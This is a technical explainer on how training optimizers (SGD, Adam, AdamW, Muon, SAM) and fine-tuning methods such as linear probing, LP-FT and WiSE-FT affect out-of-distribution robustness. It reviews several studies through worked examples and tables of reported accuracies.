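SGD, Adam and Muon weight the directions in a gradient differently. For example, the gradient matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has a strength of 4 in one direction and 2 in another. A plain SGD step keeps that two-to-one ratio. Adam's first step replaces each entry with its sign, which gives a matrix of ones with strengths 2 and 0, so the step loses the weaker direction. Muon gives both directions a strength of 1.

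Differences between optimizers matter because many settings of the weights can fit the same training data. Suppose a linear model has to predict 1 from two features with the values 3 and 1, starting from zero weights. SGD changes each weight in proportion to its feature and ends at 0.3 and 0.1. Adam, with its averaging switched off, changes both weights equally and ends at 0.25 and 0.25. Both models predict exactly 1. If a shift reverses the sign of the second feature and the correct answer is still 1, the SGD model predicts 0.8 and the Adam model 0.5. If it reverses the first feature instead, they predict −0.8 and −0.5, so the Adam model is closer. The optimizer determines how much the model relies on each feature, but which model is more robust depends on the shift.

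### Momentum SGD against Adam

Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained more than 20,000 models with five optimizers. The non-adaptive optimizers were plain SGD, SGD with momentum, and Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights. The adaptive ones were RMSProp and Adam. The study used ten data sets, which were the seven image sets in the domain generalization benchmark DomainBed, two sets of online reviews and comments, and the Backgrounds Challenge, which pastes objects from ImageNet pictures onto the backgrounds of other pictures.

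For each optimizer, an automated search looked for settings that gave high accuracy on held-out ID data. Naganuma and colleagues kept every model from the search, sorted the models into ID accuracy bins ten points wide, and compared average OOD accuracy within each bin. They concluded that, at high ID accuracy, momentum SGD beats Adam on 11 of 12 tasks. (Two of the data sets count twice, because a second architecture was also trained on each.)

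The number of tasks on which non-adaptive optimizers win depends on the comparison. If we compare each optimizer's ten best models by ID validation accuracy, the best non-adaptive optimizer beats the best adaptive one on 11 tasks, and momentum SGD beats Adam on ten. In the top ID accuracy bin, momentum SGD beats Adam on nine. The table shows some of the tasks and, for the bins, the standard deviation among models.

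| Task | Best OOD run, momentum | Best OOD run, Adam | Top ID bin, momentum | Top ID bin, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds Challenge | 80.1% | 77.9% | 75.0 ± 4.7% | 69.1 ± 5.6% |
| CivilComments | 57.7% | 46.8% | 44.8 ± 6.6% | 23.6 ± 7.4% |
| PACS | 89.6% | 89.3% | 78.6 ± 6.1% | 70.9 ± 7.0% |
| Terra Incognita | 62.4% | 61.4% | 42.2 ± 8.3% | 40.8 ± 8.1% |
| Rotated MNIST | 95.4% | 96.4% | 87.8 ± 5.3% | 94.4 ± 1.9% |
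| ColoredMNIST | 34.2% | 73.9% | 12.9 ± 4.7% | 16.1 ± 8.0% |

The "best run" columns show each optimizer's run with the highest OOD accuracy, which a developer without OOD labels couldn't identify. Unlike the bins, these columns don't take ID accuracy into account.

The largest gap is on CivilComments, where models classify comments as toxic or not and the OOD score is accuracy on the worst-scoring group of comments. The Adam models score 24%, so they misclassify most of that group. Part of the gap might come from how readily a model labels a comment toxic, which a developer could adjust without retraining.

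### How well matched were the models?

Two models in the same ten-point bin can differ widely in OOD accuracy while both sit exactly on the line. On the invented baseline from the first section, a model with 90% ID accuracy has 81.4% OOD accuracy and one with 99% has 97.4%, a gap of 16 points. If Adam's models cluster near the bottom of a bin and the momentum SGD models near the top, momentum SGD will have higher OOD accuracy in that bin without any effective robustness.

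ID accuracies match more closely on PACS, whose test images differ from the training images in style. Tuned networks had 96.8% ID accuracy with either optimizer, but 87.0% OOD accuracy with momentum SGD and 83.9% with Adam. The gap is in the expected direction but uncertain. When Naganuma and colleagues varied the random seed, momentum SGD scored 86.5%, 86.5% and 87.7%, and Adam scored 81.2%, 87.1% and 85.7%. The average difference is 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.8. The gap also shrinks to less than a point when specialized objectives replace ordinary training. With invariant risk minimization, for example, both optimizers score 83.1%.

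On the Amazon reviews, momentum SGD's apparent advantage over Adam is two steps on a coarse scale. The OOD score is the accuracy for a user near the bottom of the accuracy ranking, and the published values differ in steps of 1.33 points. Under the default learning-rate schedule, momentum SGD's best run scored 54.67% and Adam's scored 52.00%. Under a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve, both scored 54.67%.

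The limits on ε are more fundamental, because ε controls how adaptive Adam is. Take two weights whose gradients stay at 0.1 and 0.001. SGD moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second. With ε at its usual value of 10⁻⁸, Adam moves them equally far. With ε = 0.001, the ratio is about 2, and with ε = 1 it is about 91, close to SGD's 100. Adam can imitate momentum SGD if ε is chosen freely, so with enough tuning it should never do worse. In 2019 Choi and colleagues tuned ε freely and found that Adam never did worse on ID data.

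Naganuma and colleagues searched Adam's ε only from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³ on most tasks, to keep Adam adaptive. In a separate test, larger values brought its OOD accuracy closer to that of momentum SGD. This is good evidence that Adam's rescaling of gradients causes the gap, where there is one. The result therefore applies only to Adam as people normally use it.

They also checked whether Adam did worse because it learns faster and so overfits within a fixed number of steps. Stopping early made little difference to Adam's performance on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, so overfitting probably isn't the reason.

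### The ColoredMNIST reversal and the shape of the curves

On ColoredMNIST, where colour predicts the label in training but misleads in the test domain, the adaptive optimizers did best. RMSProp's best run reached 89.3% OOD accuracy and Adam's reached 73.9%, while no other optimizer exceeded 40.6%. Naganuma and colleagues explain this by memorization, since a network that memorizes individual images relies less on colour. As Adam's training accuracy climbed to 100%, its ID validation accuracy stayed flat and its OOD accuracy rose.

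Adam's ten best runs average 52% OOD accuracy, about what a coin flip would score, so this result is a poor reason to choose Adam. A network can rely less on colour without having learned shape. RMSProp's 89.3% is too high to come from shape alone, because 15% of the labels are wrong in the version of the data that Naganuma and colleagues describe, which limits a model that uses only shape to 85%. To score higher, a model must associate each colour with the opposite label from the one it usually has in training, and such a model would fail on the training domains. When Naganuma and colleagues chose models by ID accuracy instead, every optimizer scored about 10% OOD.

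Across all the data sets, the curve of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy takes one of three shapes. DomainNet shows a "linear return". PACS and the other DomainBed sets show an "increasing return", where the last few points of ID accuracy bring the largest OOD gains. CivilComments shows a "diminishing return", where OOD accuracy levels off as ID accuracy keeps rising. Not all of the curves become straight on probit axes.

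The shape of the curve affects how far one can trust the bins. Where the curve is steep, a small difference in ID accuracy produces a large difference in OOD accuracy, so the eight-point gap on PACS in the table may be mostly due to poor matching. The gap on CivilComments is more credible because small ID differences hardly matter where the curve is flat. That gap also appeared under all eight learning-rate schedules tried, ranging from 3 to 12 points.

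### AdamW ahead in fine-tuning

Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, found the opposite ranking. They fine-tuned seven pretrained models on five data sets with a distribution shift. The models were four vision transformers (two from CLIP), the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt, and two ResNets. For each optimizer, they tried six learning rates and used ID validation accuracy to choose the learning rate and stopping point. SGD here includes momentum unless stated otherwise. On average, AdamW reached 91.5% ID and 76.0% OOD accuracy, and SGD reached 90.3% and 72.0%.

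AdamW has higher ID and OOD accuracy, so some of its 4.0-point OOD gain is movement along the line. One of the CLIP models, ViT-B/16, gives a rough idea of how much. It reached 90.0% ID and 67.9% OOD accuracy with SGD, and AdamW raised these by 2.1 and 8.1 points. The ID gain is 0.13 units on the probit scale. If the line had a slope of 1, OOD accuracy would rise by the same amount, to 72.4%, which would account for 4.5 of the 8.1 points. A slope of about 1.85 would account for all of them.

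The remaining 3.6 points are not an estimate of ρ. The slope is an assumption, and the accuracies are averages over five data sets that needn't share a line. Repeating the calculation for each data set is more informative:

| Data set | What changes | ID accuracy, SGD → AdamW | OOD gain at slope 1 | Actual OOD gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Later satellite images, from Africa | 67.0 → 70.1% | +3.4 | +3.4 |
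| Living-17 | New subtypes, such as polar bears for black bears | 97.8 → 98.1% | +1.7 | +2.8 |
| DomainNet | Sketches to photographs | 88.8 → 95.0% | +12.2 | +16.4 |
| Waterbirds | Backgrounds stop predicting the type of bird | 97.2 → 97.7% | +3.2 | +9.4 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 99.4 → 99.5% | +1.3 | +8.9 |

On FMoW, where earlier testbeds found a tight linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy, the ID gain explains the whole OOD gain. This also holds across all seven models, where AdamW adds an average of 2.6 points of ID accuracy and 1.8 points of OOD accuracy, less than the 2.8 points of OOD accuracy that a slope of 1 predicts. The OOD gains that far exceed what ID accuracy predicts are on Waterbirds and Camelyon17, where models with equal ID accuracy can rely on different features.

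Even those surpluses depend on the model. On Camelyon17, AdamW lowers the OOD accuracy of a vision transformer pretrained with ImageNet labels by 4.7 points. The DomainNet row is nearly useless for comparison because the 90% confidence interval for SGD's OOD accuracy is ±18 points.

SGD can also be more robust than AdamW at nearly equal ID accuracy. On Living-17, ConvNeXt has almost the same ID accuracy with both optimizers (98.7% with SGD and 98.6% with AdamW), but its OOD accuracy is 94.0% with SGD and 90.3% with AdamW. Kumar and colleagues note that SGD tends to do well when the fine-tuning images resemble the pretraining images, as they do here.

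### The first layer

AdamW helps some models much more than others. It changes average OOD accuracy by only +0.5 and −0.1 points for the two ResNets, but raises it by 15.4 points for ViT-L/14, the larger CLIP model. To investigate why, Kumar and colleagues measured each layer's gradient just before fine-tuning, averaged over the training batches. In the transformers and ConvNeXt, the first layer had much larger gradients than the others. In a transformer, this layer turns image patches into vectors.

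When the first layer has large gradients, no single SGD learning rate suits the whole network. A rate high enough to train the other layers changes the first layer too much. AdamW avoids this because it divides each weight's step by the usual size of that weight's gradient.

To test the idea, they froze the first layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights, and trained everything else with SGD. This raised SGD's average OOD accuracy from 72.0% to 76.7%, slightly above AdamW's 76.0%. Freezing the layer under AdamW added only 0.5 points, which fits the idea that AdamW already avoids most of the damage. CLIP ViT-B/16 provides a nearly exact comparison at matched accuracy. SGD with a frozen first layer and ordinary AdamW both average 92.1% on ID data, and they average 75.9% and 76.0% on OOD data, so the choice of optimizer makes no visible difference to the OOD average once SGD's first layer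 is frozen.

Freezing may also help for a reason unrelated to SGD. On Camelyon17, it raised the OOD accuracy of the two ResNets by 4.8 and 6.2 points, though their first-layer gradients were not unusually large. Keeping the pretrained low-level features may protect a model against a new hospital's stains. LAMB and LARS, two optimizers that even out the step sizes between layers, closed only part of the gap for CLIP ViT-B/16, reaching 73.2% and 69.6% OOD accuracy. So oversized first-layer steps are a good explanation, though they may not explain everything.

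The large gradients seem to come from a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers. The ResNets used SGD for pretraining, while modern transformers and ConvNeXt need AdamW. To separate this from the effect of architecture, Kumar and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet with each optimizer. The AdamW version had the large first-layer gradients and did worse on OOD data when fine-tuned with SGD, while the SGD version had neither problem. Changing the architecture had smaller effects.

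### Muon on corrupted images and text

Muon has become common in training large language models because models train faster with it. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, asked whether models trained with it also learn better features. They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet and two small language models on web text. They kept the architecture, data and number of training steps the same across optimizers, and tuned the learning rate for each. They tested the classifiers on ImageNet-C and the language models on text with artificial typing errors. The language models are scored by perplexity, where lower is better.

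| Model | Measure | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | 31.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S (transformer) | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | 49.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 | Perplexity with typing errors | – | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Perplexity with typing errors | – | 33.6 | 31.9 |

Muon has the best average in every row, though on the ResNet its lead over SGD is only 0.3 points, and SGD does slightly better on blur and digital corruptions. Adam's low score on the ResNet may be partly due to weaker regularization. Every optimizer used the same weight decay setting, but each step shrinks the weights in proportion to that setting times the learning rate, and Adam usually needs a much smaller learning rate than SGD.

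None of this shows effective robustness. Ruan and colleagues chose each optimizer's settings by its best clean validation score, but they didn't match those scores between optimizers, and they don't report the clean accuracies or perplexities. An optimizer that learns faster should produce a better model in the same number of steps, and a better model normally does better on corrupted data too. If ViT-S has a clean accuracy of about 80% and the line has a slope of 1, an extra 1.2 points of clean accuracy would be enough to explain Muon's 1.7-point advantage over Adam.

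The text results look even more like a general improvement. For GPT-2, Muon's advantage in loss (the logarithm of perplexity) is 0.047 for inserted letters, 0.046 for dropped letters, 0.046 for neighbouring keys and 0.048 for swapped letters. A model that was simply about 0.047 better at predicting text would produce these numbers. However, the four kinds of typing error may be too alike to reveal a difference, and only the perplexities on clean text could show whether Muon also improves robustness.

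### A margin theorem at equal loss

Ruan and colleagues also proved a result at fixed training loss. Their model is a linear classifier whose classes form m groups of n, much as dog breeds form a group within ImageNet. Each class has exactly one input, made of a part of strength *a* shared with its group and a part of strength *b* unique to the class. The optimizers run in an idealized form, with tiny steps and no momentum.

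Training then separates the groups from one another and the classes within each group, at different rates. The ratio of between-group to within-group separation is

- √(1 + a²n/b²) for Muon,
- 1 + an/b for Adam.

Adam's ratio is always larger, so Adam reaches a given loss with less separation between similar classes. The margin, the gap between the scores of the right class and the highest-scoring wrong class, is therefore smaller.

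With 100 groups of 100 classes and a = b, the ratios are about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam. At a training loss of 0.1, or about 90% confidence in the right class, the margins are 10.5 for Muon and 6.9 for Adam. Muon also beats plain gradient descent in this model, except at extremely low losses.

The theorem shows that optimizers can reach the same loss with measurably different solutions. It doesn't show that the difference helps under a natural shift, because the model has no test distribution and every input appears in training. With a wide margin, the scores can change a good deal before the answer does, but how much they change on photographs from a new source depends on the weights and the shift.

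### Between an AdamW solution and a Muon solution

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, approach the same question by examining the weights. They start from earlier proofs about which weights training can converge to. If AdamW converges with weight decay λ, no single weight is larger than 1/λ in absolute value. If Muon converges, the largest singular value of each weight matrix (the most it can stretch a vector) is at most 1/λ. With λ = 1, a two-by-two matrix of ones satisfies AdamW's limit but breaks Muon's, because its largest singular value is 2.

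Zhang and colleagues proved that, for two-layer networks that are wide enough, a path of equally good solutions joins any two solutions within one optimizer's limits. For a narrow network, they constructed a data set on which AdamW and Muon both reach zero loss, but every path between their solutions passes through a loss of at least ½.

The results for small GPT-2 models were less dramatic. The researchers aligned an AdamW model with a Muon model and found a path between them along which the validation loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55. The weights changed a great deal along this path, so models with nearly the same loss can have very different weights. In one layer, the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which a matrix acts strongly, rose from 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end.

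They also tested models from such paths on text from a different source than the training text, such as stories for models trained on Wikipedia. Partway along the path, the OOD loss fell below the value interpolated between the two ends. The better end can still be the best model in such a case. If the ends have OOD losses of 5.0 and 4.6, a midpoint at 4.7 is below the interpolated 4.8 but above 4.6. The result is still interesting because the ID loss stayed slightly above its own interpolated value. Blending any two models might have this effect, so crediting the mixture of optimizers would require comparing these paths with paths between two models trained with the same optimizer.

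### Learning rate, batch size, flat minima and averaging

The learning-rate schedule can matter as much as the optimizer. On CivilComments, Naganuma and colleagues found that momentum SGD's best OOD score ranged from 47.5% to 57.7% across eight schedules, while Adam's stayed between 44.0% and 46.8%. These figures come without ID accuracies, so the better schedules may just have produced models that were more accurate overall. The effect of batch size can't be isolated because the search varied it along with the other settings, and only between 64 and 128 on most image tasks.

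Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) resembles adversarial training but perturbs the weights instead of the pixels:

minimize over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(θ + δ).

It looks for flat regions, where small changes to the weights don't raise the loss much. Naganuma and colleagues tried it on two data sets:

| Data set | Measure | Momentum SGD | Adam | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | ID accuracy | 96.8% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
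| PACS | OOD accuracy | 87.0% | 83.9% | 86.7% |
| Amazon reviews | ID accuracy | 72.5% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Amazon reviews | OOD accuracy | 53.3% | 52.7% | 54.0% |

SAM has the highest ID accuracy on both data sets, but it shows no sign of effective robustness compared with momentum SGD. On the reviews, its extra ID accuracy would predict an OOD gain of about 1.1 points at a slope of 1, but the actual gain is 0.7. On PACS, its OOD accuracy is slightly lower despite the higher ID accuracy. Two data sets and a single perturbation size r are too few to rule out a benefit in other settings.

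Averaging weights within one training run is also meant to find flat regions of the loss. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) uses the mean of the weights from several points late in training as the final model, and SWAD adapts SWA to domain generalization. Naganuma and colleagues tested neither method, so their 20,000 models offer no evidence about either. Because averaging may raise ID accuracy too, a fair test would compare the averaged model with other models of the same ID accuracy, not with the last checkpoint of its own run.

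### Can this fit with the testbeds?

Miller and colleagues found that a ResNet stayed on the CIFAR-10.2 line however they set its learning rate, momentum and weight decay. They didn't compare different optimizers in the same controlled way, so their result doesn't directly contradict either ranking. The closest evidence from the optimizer studies is consistent with their result. AdamW's gains on FMoW are no larger than its ID gains predict. For small networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Naganuma and colleagues report averages of 42.9% for momentum SGD and 42.1% for Adam, with a spread of almost seven points among the models trained with each optimizer.

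Optimizers that reach similar ID accuracy differ most clearly in OOD accuracy on other kinds of shift, such as new backgrounds, hospitals and demographic groups. There, as in the two-feature example, an optimizer can change OOD accuracy without changing ID accuracy if it changes how much the model relies on each feature. This probably matters much less on a rebuilt test set.

The pretraining optimizer may explain part of the disagreement over which optimizer is better. Most of the models in Naganuma and colleagues' study were also pretrained. DomainBed's standard ResNet-50 starts from ImageNet weights, and SGD is the usual optimizer for training such networks, so fine-tuning them with SGD involves no mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers. When Naganuma and colleagues used a vision transformer on PACS instead, momentum SGD's lead over Adam fell to 0.2 points.

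But a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers can't be the whole explanation. Momentum SGD has its largest lead on CivilComments, where the network is DistilBERT, which belongs to a family of language models normally pretrained with Adam. If a mismatch were always harmful, Adam should have done better there. Momentum SGD also did better on the Backgrounds Challenge, where the networks were trained from scratch and so had no pretraining optimizer to match. An extension of that comparison could isolate the optimizer's effect by training one architecture from scratch with SGD, AdamW and Muon to a range of ID accuracies, then checking whether the three sets of models share a line on ImageNetV2 and on ImageNet-R.

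## Can the way a model is fine-tuned preserve its robustness?

Some fine-tuning methods keep part of the effective robustness that a model gained in pretraining, while ordinary fine-tuning loses much of it, and nearly all of it on ImageNetV2. A broadly pretrained model starts above the line because of its pretraining data, so a fine-tuning method that leaves it above the line may simply remove less robustness than ordinary fine-tuning does, without adding any.

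### How ρ rises and disappears

Most studies measure a model only after training has finished. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured ρ after every epoch. They fine-tuned six ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.1. They also fine-tuned ResNets pretrained on Google's JFT images on ImageNet, and tested them on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

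Each time, ρ rose during fine-tuning, peaked and then fell. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 it was gone by the time training converged, but on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet some remained. Networks that started from random weights had no significant ρ at any point, which agrees with the earlier finding that a ResNet trained from scratch stays on the CIFAR-10.2 line from epoch to epoch.

A model can lose ρ while its OOD accuracy improves. The baseline for CIFAR-10.1 in this study is logit β(x) = 0.83 · logit(x) − 0.47, which predicts 79.5% OOD accuracy at 90% ID accuracy and 87.8% at 95%. Suppose a model has 90% ID and 83% OOD accuracy halfway through fine-tuning, and 95% and 87.8% at the end. Its ρ has dropped from 3.5 points to zero, but its OOD accuracy has risen by 4.8 points. Stopping early to preserve ρ would give a model with lower ID and OOD accuracy.

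The details of fine-tuning made little difference. Andreassen and colleagues changed the learning rate, replaced the usual loss with squared error, and trained only the last layer, but ρ still rose and fell in much the same way. The last-layer result is the most informative because the pretrained features don't change. Fitting a new output layer to the ID images is evidently enough to bring a model back to the line on these test sets.

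### What raises the peak, and what fails to hold it

Peak ρ depends on the pretraining data. For the larger networks, peak ρ on CIFAR-10.1 was lowest after pretraining on ordinary ImageNet, higher after ImageNet-21k (a larger version with about 21,000 classes) and highest after JFT. The smallest network did not follow this pattern. When models were pretrained on random subsets of JFT, the peak rose with subset size up to 32 million images and then levelled off, perhaps because every model had the same number of pretraining steps. Training on ordinary ImageNet after ImageNet-21k and before CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about a point.

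The difficulty of the fine-tuning images also affects robustness. A network fine-tuned on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images had a higher ρ but lower ID accuracy than one fine-tuned on 5,000 easy or random images. Andreassen and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10.1 contains more hard images than CIFAR-10, so training on hard images may simply make the training set more like CIFAR-10.1.

Models at their peak also make unusual predictions. Every model in the ImageNet testbed misclassified the same 4.8% of the test images, but the best JFT model got 10% of those right. These 237 images came from 198 classes, and the researchers saw no pattern in them. Such a model violates Mania and Sra's condition that better models rarely fail where worse ones succeed. After the same model converged, its predictions again resembled those of the testbed models.

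Andreassen and colleagues then tried to keep ρ high at high ID accuracy, and nothing worked:

- **Replaying old data.** Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 cut its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept it at 63%, but ρ on CIFAR-10.1 was no higher.
- **Keeping the old output layer.** They mapped the CIFAR-10 classes to ImageNet classes, so that the network didn't need a new output layer. ρ at the end of training was about the same.
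- **Phasing out easy images.** They started with all of CIFAR-10 and gradually removed the easiest images, with no effect. Switching to hard images at the end did raise ρ, but lowered ID accuracy.

With replay, the network retained most of what it had learned from ImageNet but still returned to the line. This is surprising because forgetting the pretraining data is the obvious explanation for the loss of ρ.

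On iWildCam's animal photographs, pretrained networks don't return to the line formed by networks trained from scratch. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) reproduced the two separate lines with networks fine-tuned for different numbers of epochs. Miller and colleagues were also fine-tuning on iWildCam when they saw ρ rise with weight decay. Weight decay pulls weights toward zero, not toward their pretrained values, so it isn't clear why it should preserve the robustness gained from pretraining.

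### How a new output layer distorts old features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation of why training the whole network can reduce robustness. They compare full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained features and trains only the output layer, or head.

Their model is a two-layer linear network that predicts vᵀBx. The matrix B turns an input x into k features, and the head v turns the features into a prediction. Pretraining supplies a good B, but the head is new, so it starts at random values or zero. With the training inputs as the rows of X and the correct answers in Y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the features is

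∇_B L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

The term in brackets is the network's error on each example. While the new head is still wrong, these errors are large and cause large changes to B. But the gradient's last factor is X, so if the training data have no component in some direction u, then Xu = 0 and the features for that direction don't change. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only in the directions that the ID data cover, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion.

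A made-up example with two inputs shows the damage full fine-tuning can do. The correct answer is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has found the right feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the correct head is v = 1. In the training data, x₂ is always zero. Linear probing finds v = 1 and is right everywhere. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together until their product is 1, and with very small steps it ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The network now predicts every training example correctly, but b₂ is still 1, so for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it predicts 0.79 instead of 1. If v starts at 3, it ends at 2.85, and the network predicts 2.85 for the same input.

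The general theorem gives a lower limit on the OOD error of full fine-tuning:

√L_OOD ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ].

Here w is the correct set of weights for the whole network, σ is the smallest amount by which the OOD data vary in any direction, and θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data. The most important quantities are φ, which measures how far the head's starting point is from the correct head, and ε, the error in the pretrained features. A worse starting head raises the limit, but because ε is subtracted, poor features make it useless.

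The proof uses the link between v and B shown in the example. For the model to be right in the missing directions, where the features never change, the head has to reach its correct value. But the head can't move far without the features in the covered directions changing too, which makes those features wrong. This holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't help.

The remedy, called LP-FT, is to find a good head by linear probing and then start full fine-tuning from that head. In the example, the head is already at 1 when fine-tuning begins, so the errors are zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. The proof for LP-FT covers only perfect pretrained features, for which linear probing alone would be enough.

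### Linear probing first, in practice

Kumar and colleagues tested the three methods on ten shifts, using ResNet-50s for most of them and a CLIP model for ImageNet. They chose the settings using ID validation data. Each cell gives ID accuracy, then OOD accuracy.

| Task and shift | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 97.3%, 82.4% | 91.8%, 85.1% | 97.5%, 90.7% |
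| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3%, 92.3% | 91.8%, 82.7% | 97.5%, 93.5% |
| Living-17 (new animal subtypes) | 97.1%, 77.8% | 96.5%, 82.2% | 97.8%, 82.6% |
| Entity-30 (new object subtypes) | 93.6%, 60.7% | 90.6%, 63.2% | 93.7%, 62.3% |
| DomainNet (sketches to other styles) | 84.5%, 55.5% | 89.4%, 79.7% | 91.6%, 80.7% |
| FMoW (North America to Africa and Europe) | 56.5%, 32.0% | 49.1%, 36.6% | 51.8%, 36.8% |
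| Average over all shifts | 85.1%, 59.3% | 82.9%, 66.2% | 85.7%, 68.9% |

The first row is close to a matched-accuracy comparison. LP-FT and full fine-tuning differ by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8.3 points on STL-10. If the line had a slope of 1 on probit axes, the ID difference would account for about one of the 8.3 points. However, the networks learned their features from unlabelled images in ImageNet, which is also the source of STL-10's images. Full fine-tuning may therefore have partly erased features suited to the test images, while LP-FT kept them.

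The result is different on CIFAR-10.1, where ρ is about −0.2 points for full fine-tuning, +0.4 for linear probing and +0.6 for LP-FT, using the baseline from Andreassen and colleagues. All three methods are on the line to within the noise of a test set with only 2,000 images. Linear probing scores ten points lower than the others on the shifted images because it scores lower on CIFAR-10 itself.

These results help explain why Andreassen and colleagues found that ρ vanished even with frozen features. They tested last-layer training on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, where the test images closely resemble the ID images and distorted features should do little harm. Freezing the features helps on larger shifts. With CLIP, linear probing beats full fine-tuning by 18.2 points on ImageNet-R and 17.9 on ImageNet-A, though it is 2.0 points less accurate on ImageNet and 1.8 points less on ImageNetV2.

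Several checks support the theory. Kumar and colleagues chose each method's stopping point and learning rate by OOD accuracy, the only time they used OOD data for anything but the final test. Full fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing. With a weaker set of pretrained features on Living-17, full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on both tests, which is consistent with the theory when ε is large.

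The direct measurement of distortion is less convincing. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the OOD features moved 89% as far as the ID features, whereas the theory describes OOD features that do not change in some directions. The stronger evidence is that LP-FT moved both sets of features less than a tenth as far as full fine-tuning did.

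### Interpolating between the old weights and the new

LP-FT tries to limit the damage during training. WiSE-FT reverses some of it afterwards. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tune a model such as CLIP in the ordinary way and then blend every weight with its pretrained value:

θ_α = (1 − α) · θ_pretrained + α · θ_finetuned.

The blend is the zero-shot model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. It is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either model.

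The table shows a large CLIP model along this path. The values of ρ are calculated from its accuracies using the ImageNetV2 baseline of Andreassen and colleagues, which has a slope of 0.92 and an intercept of −0.49 on logit axes. These values are approximate because most of the models in the table are more accurate than those used to fit the baseline.

| α | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ρ on ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Average of five shifts |
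|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6% | 70.5% | +5.8 | 89.0% | 73.3% |
| 0.25 | 84.2% | 77.5% | +3.3 | 90.3% | 77.1% |
| 0.40 | 86.2% | 79.2% | +2.3 | 89.9% | 77.3% |
| 0.50 | 86.8% | 79.5% | +1.8 | 89.4% | 76.9% |
| 0.75 | 87.0% | 78.8% | +0.8 | 86.1% | 74.1% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2% | 76.8% | −0.1 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The models at α = 0.40 and α = 1 have the same ImageNet accuracy, 86.2%, so we can compare them without a fitted line. The α = 0.40 blend is 2.4 points more accurate on ImageNetV2, 7.1 on sketches, 8.6 on ObjectNet, 10.1 on ImageNet-R and 15.3 on ImageNet-A. This is some of the clearest evidence that choices made after pretraining can change OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy.

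On ImageNetV2, the zero-shot model has the highest ρ, and ρ falls steadily as α grows. OOD accuracy still rises at first because the gain in ordinary accuracy outweighs the loss of ρ. The blend therefore has a positive τ relative to the zero-shot model, but a lower ρ.

Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models works because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and apparently stays in a region where models on the straight line between the two have low error. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally gives a network that does no better than chance. If only the output layer was fine-tuned, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. In that case, Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow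 the better model on each.

### Who chooses α?

A developer usually has no labelled OOD data, so the benefit depends on how α is set. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. They also report results for an "optimal α", but they choose it separately for each test set by looking at its results, so those figures overstate what a developer should expect. The difference between the optimal α and 0.5 is small for most test sets, but it reaches 2.4 points on ImageNet-A for a smaller CLIP model. Wortsman and colleagues also recommended 0.5 after seeing OOD results, so its success on other shifts is better evidence.

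With α fixed at 0.5, OOD performance exceeded that of ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points on FMoW, 6.2 on iWildCam, 1.7 on CIFAR-10.1, 2.1 on CIFAR-10.2, and 9.0 and 23.2 on the two video-based test sets. ID performance fell by at most 0.3 points. FMoW and iWildCam showed gains even though the zero-shot model scored below 30% on both.

Choosing α by ID accuracy is a fair alternative, but it tends to give a value too high for the best accuracy under shift. In the results above, ImageNet accuracy peaks at 87.1% for α between 0.60 and 0.70, where average accuracy over the shifts is 75% to 76%. That average is highest, at 77.4%, when α is 0.35.

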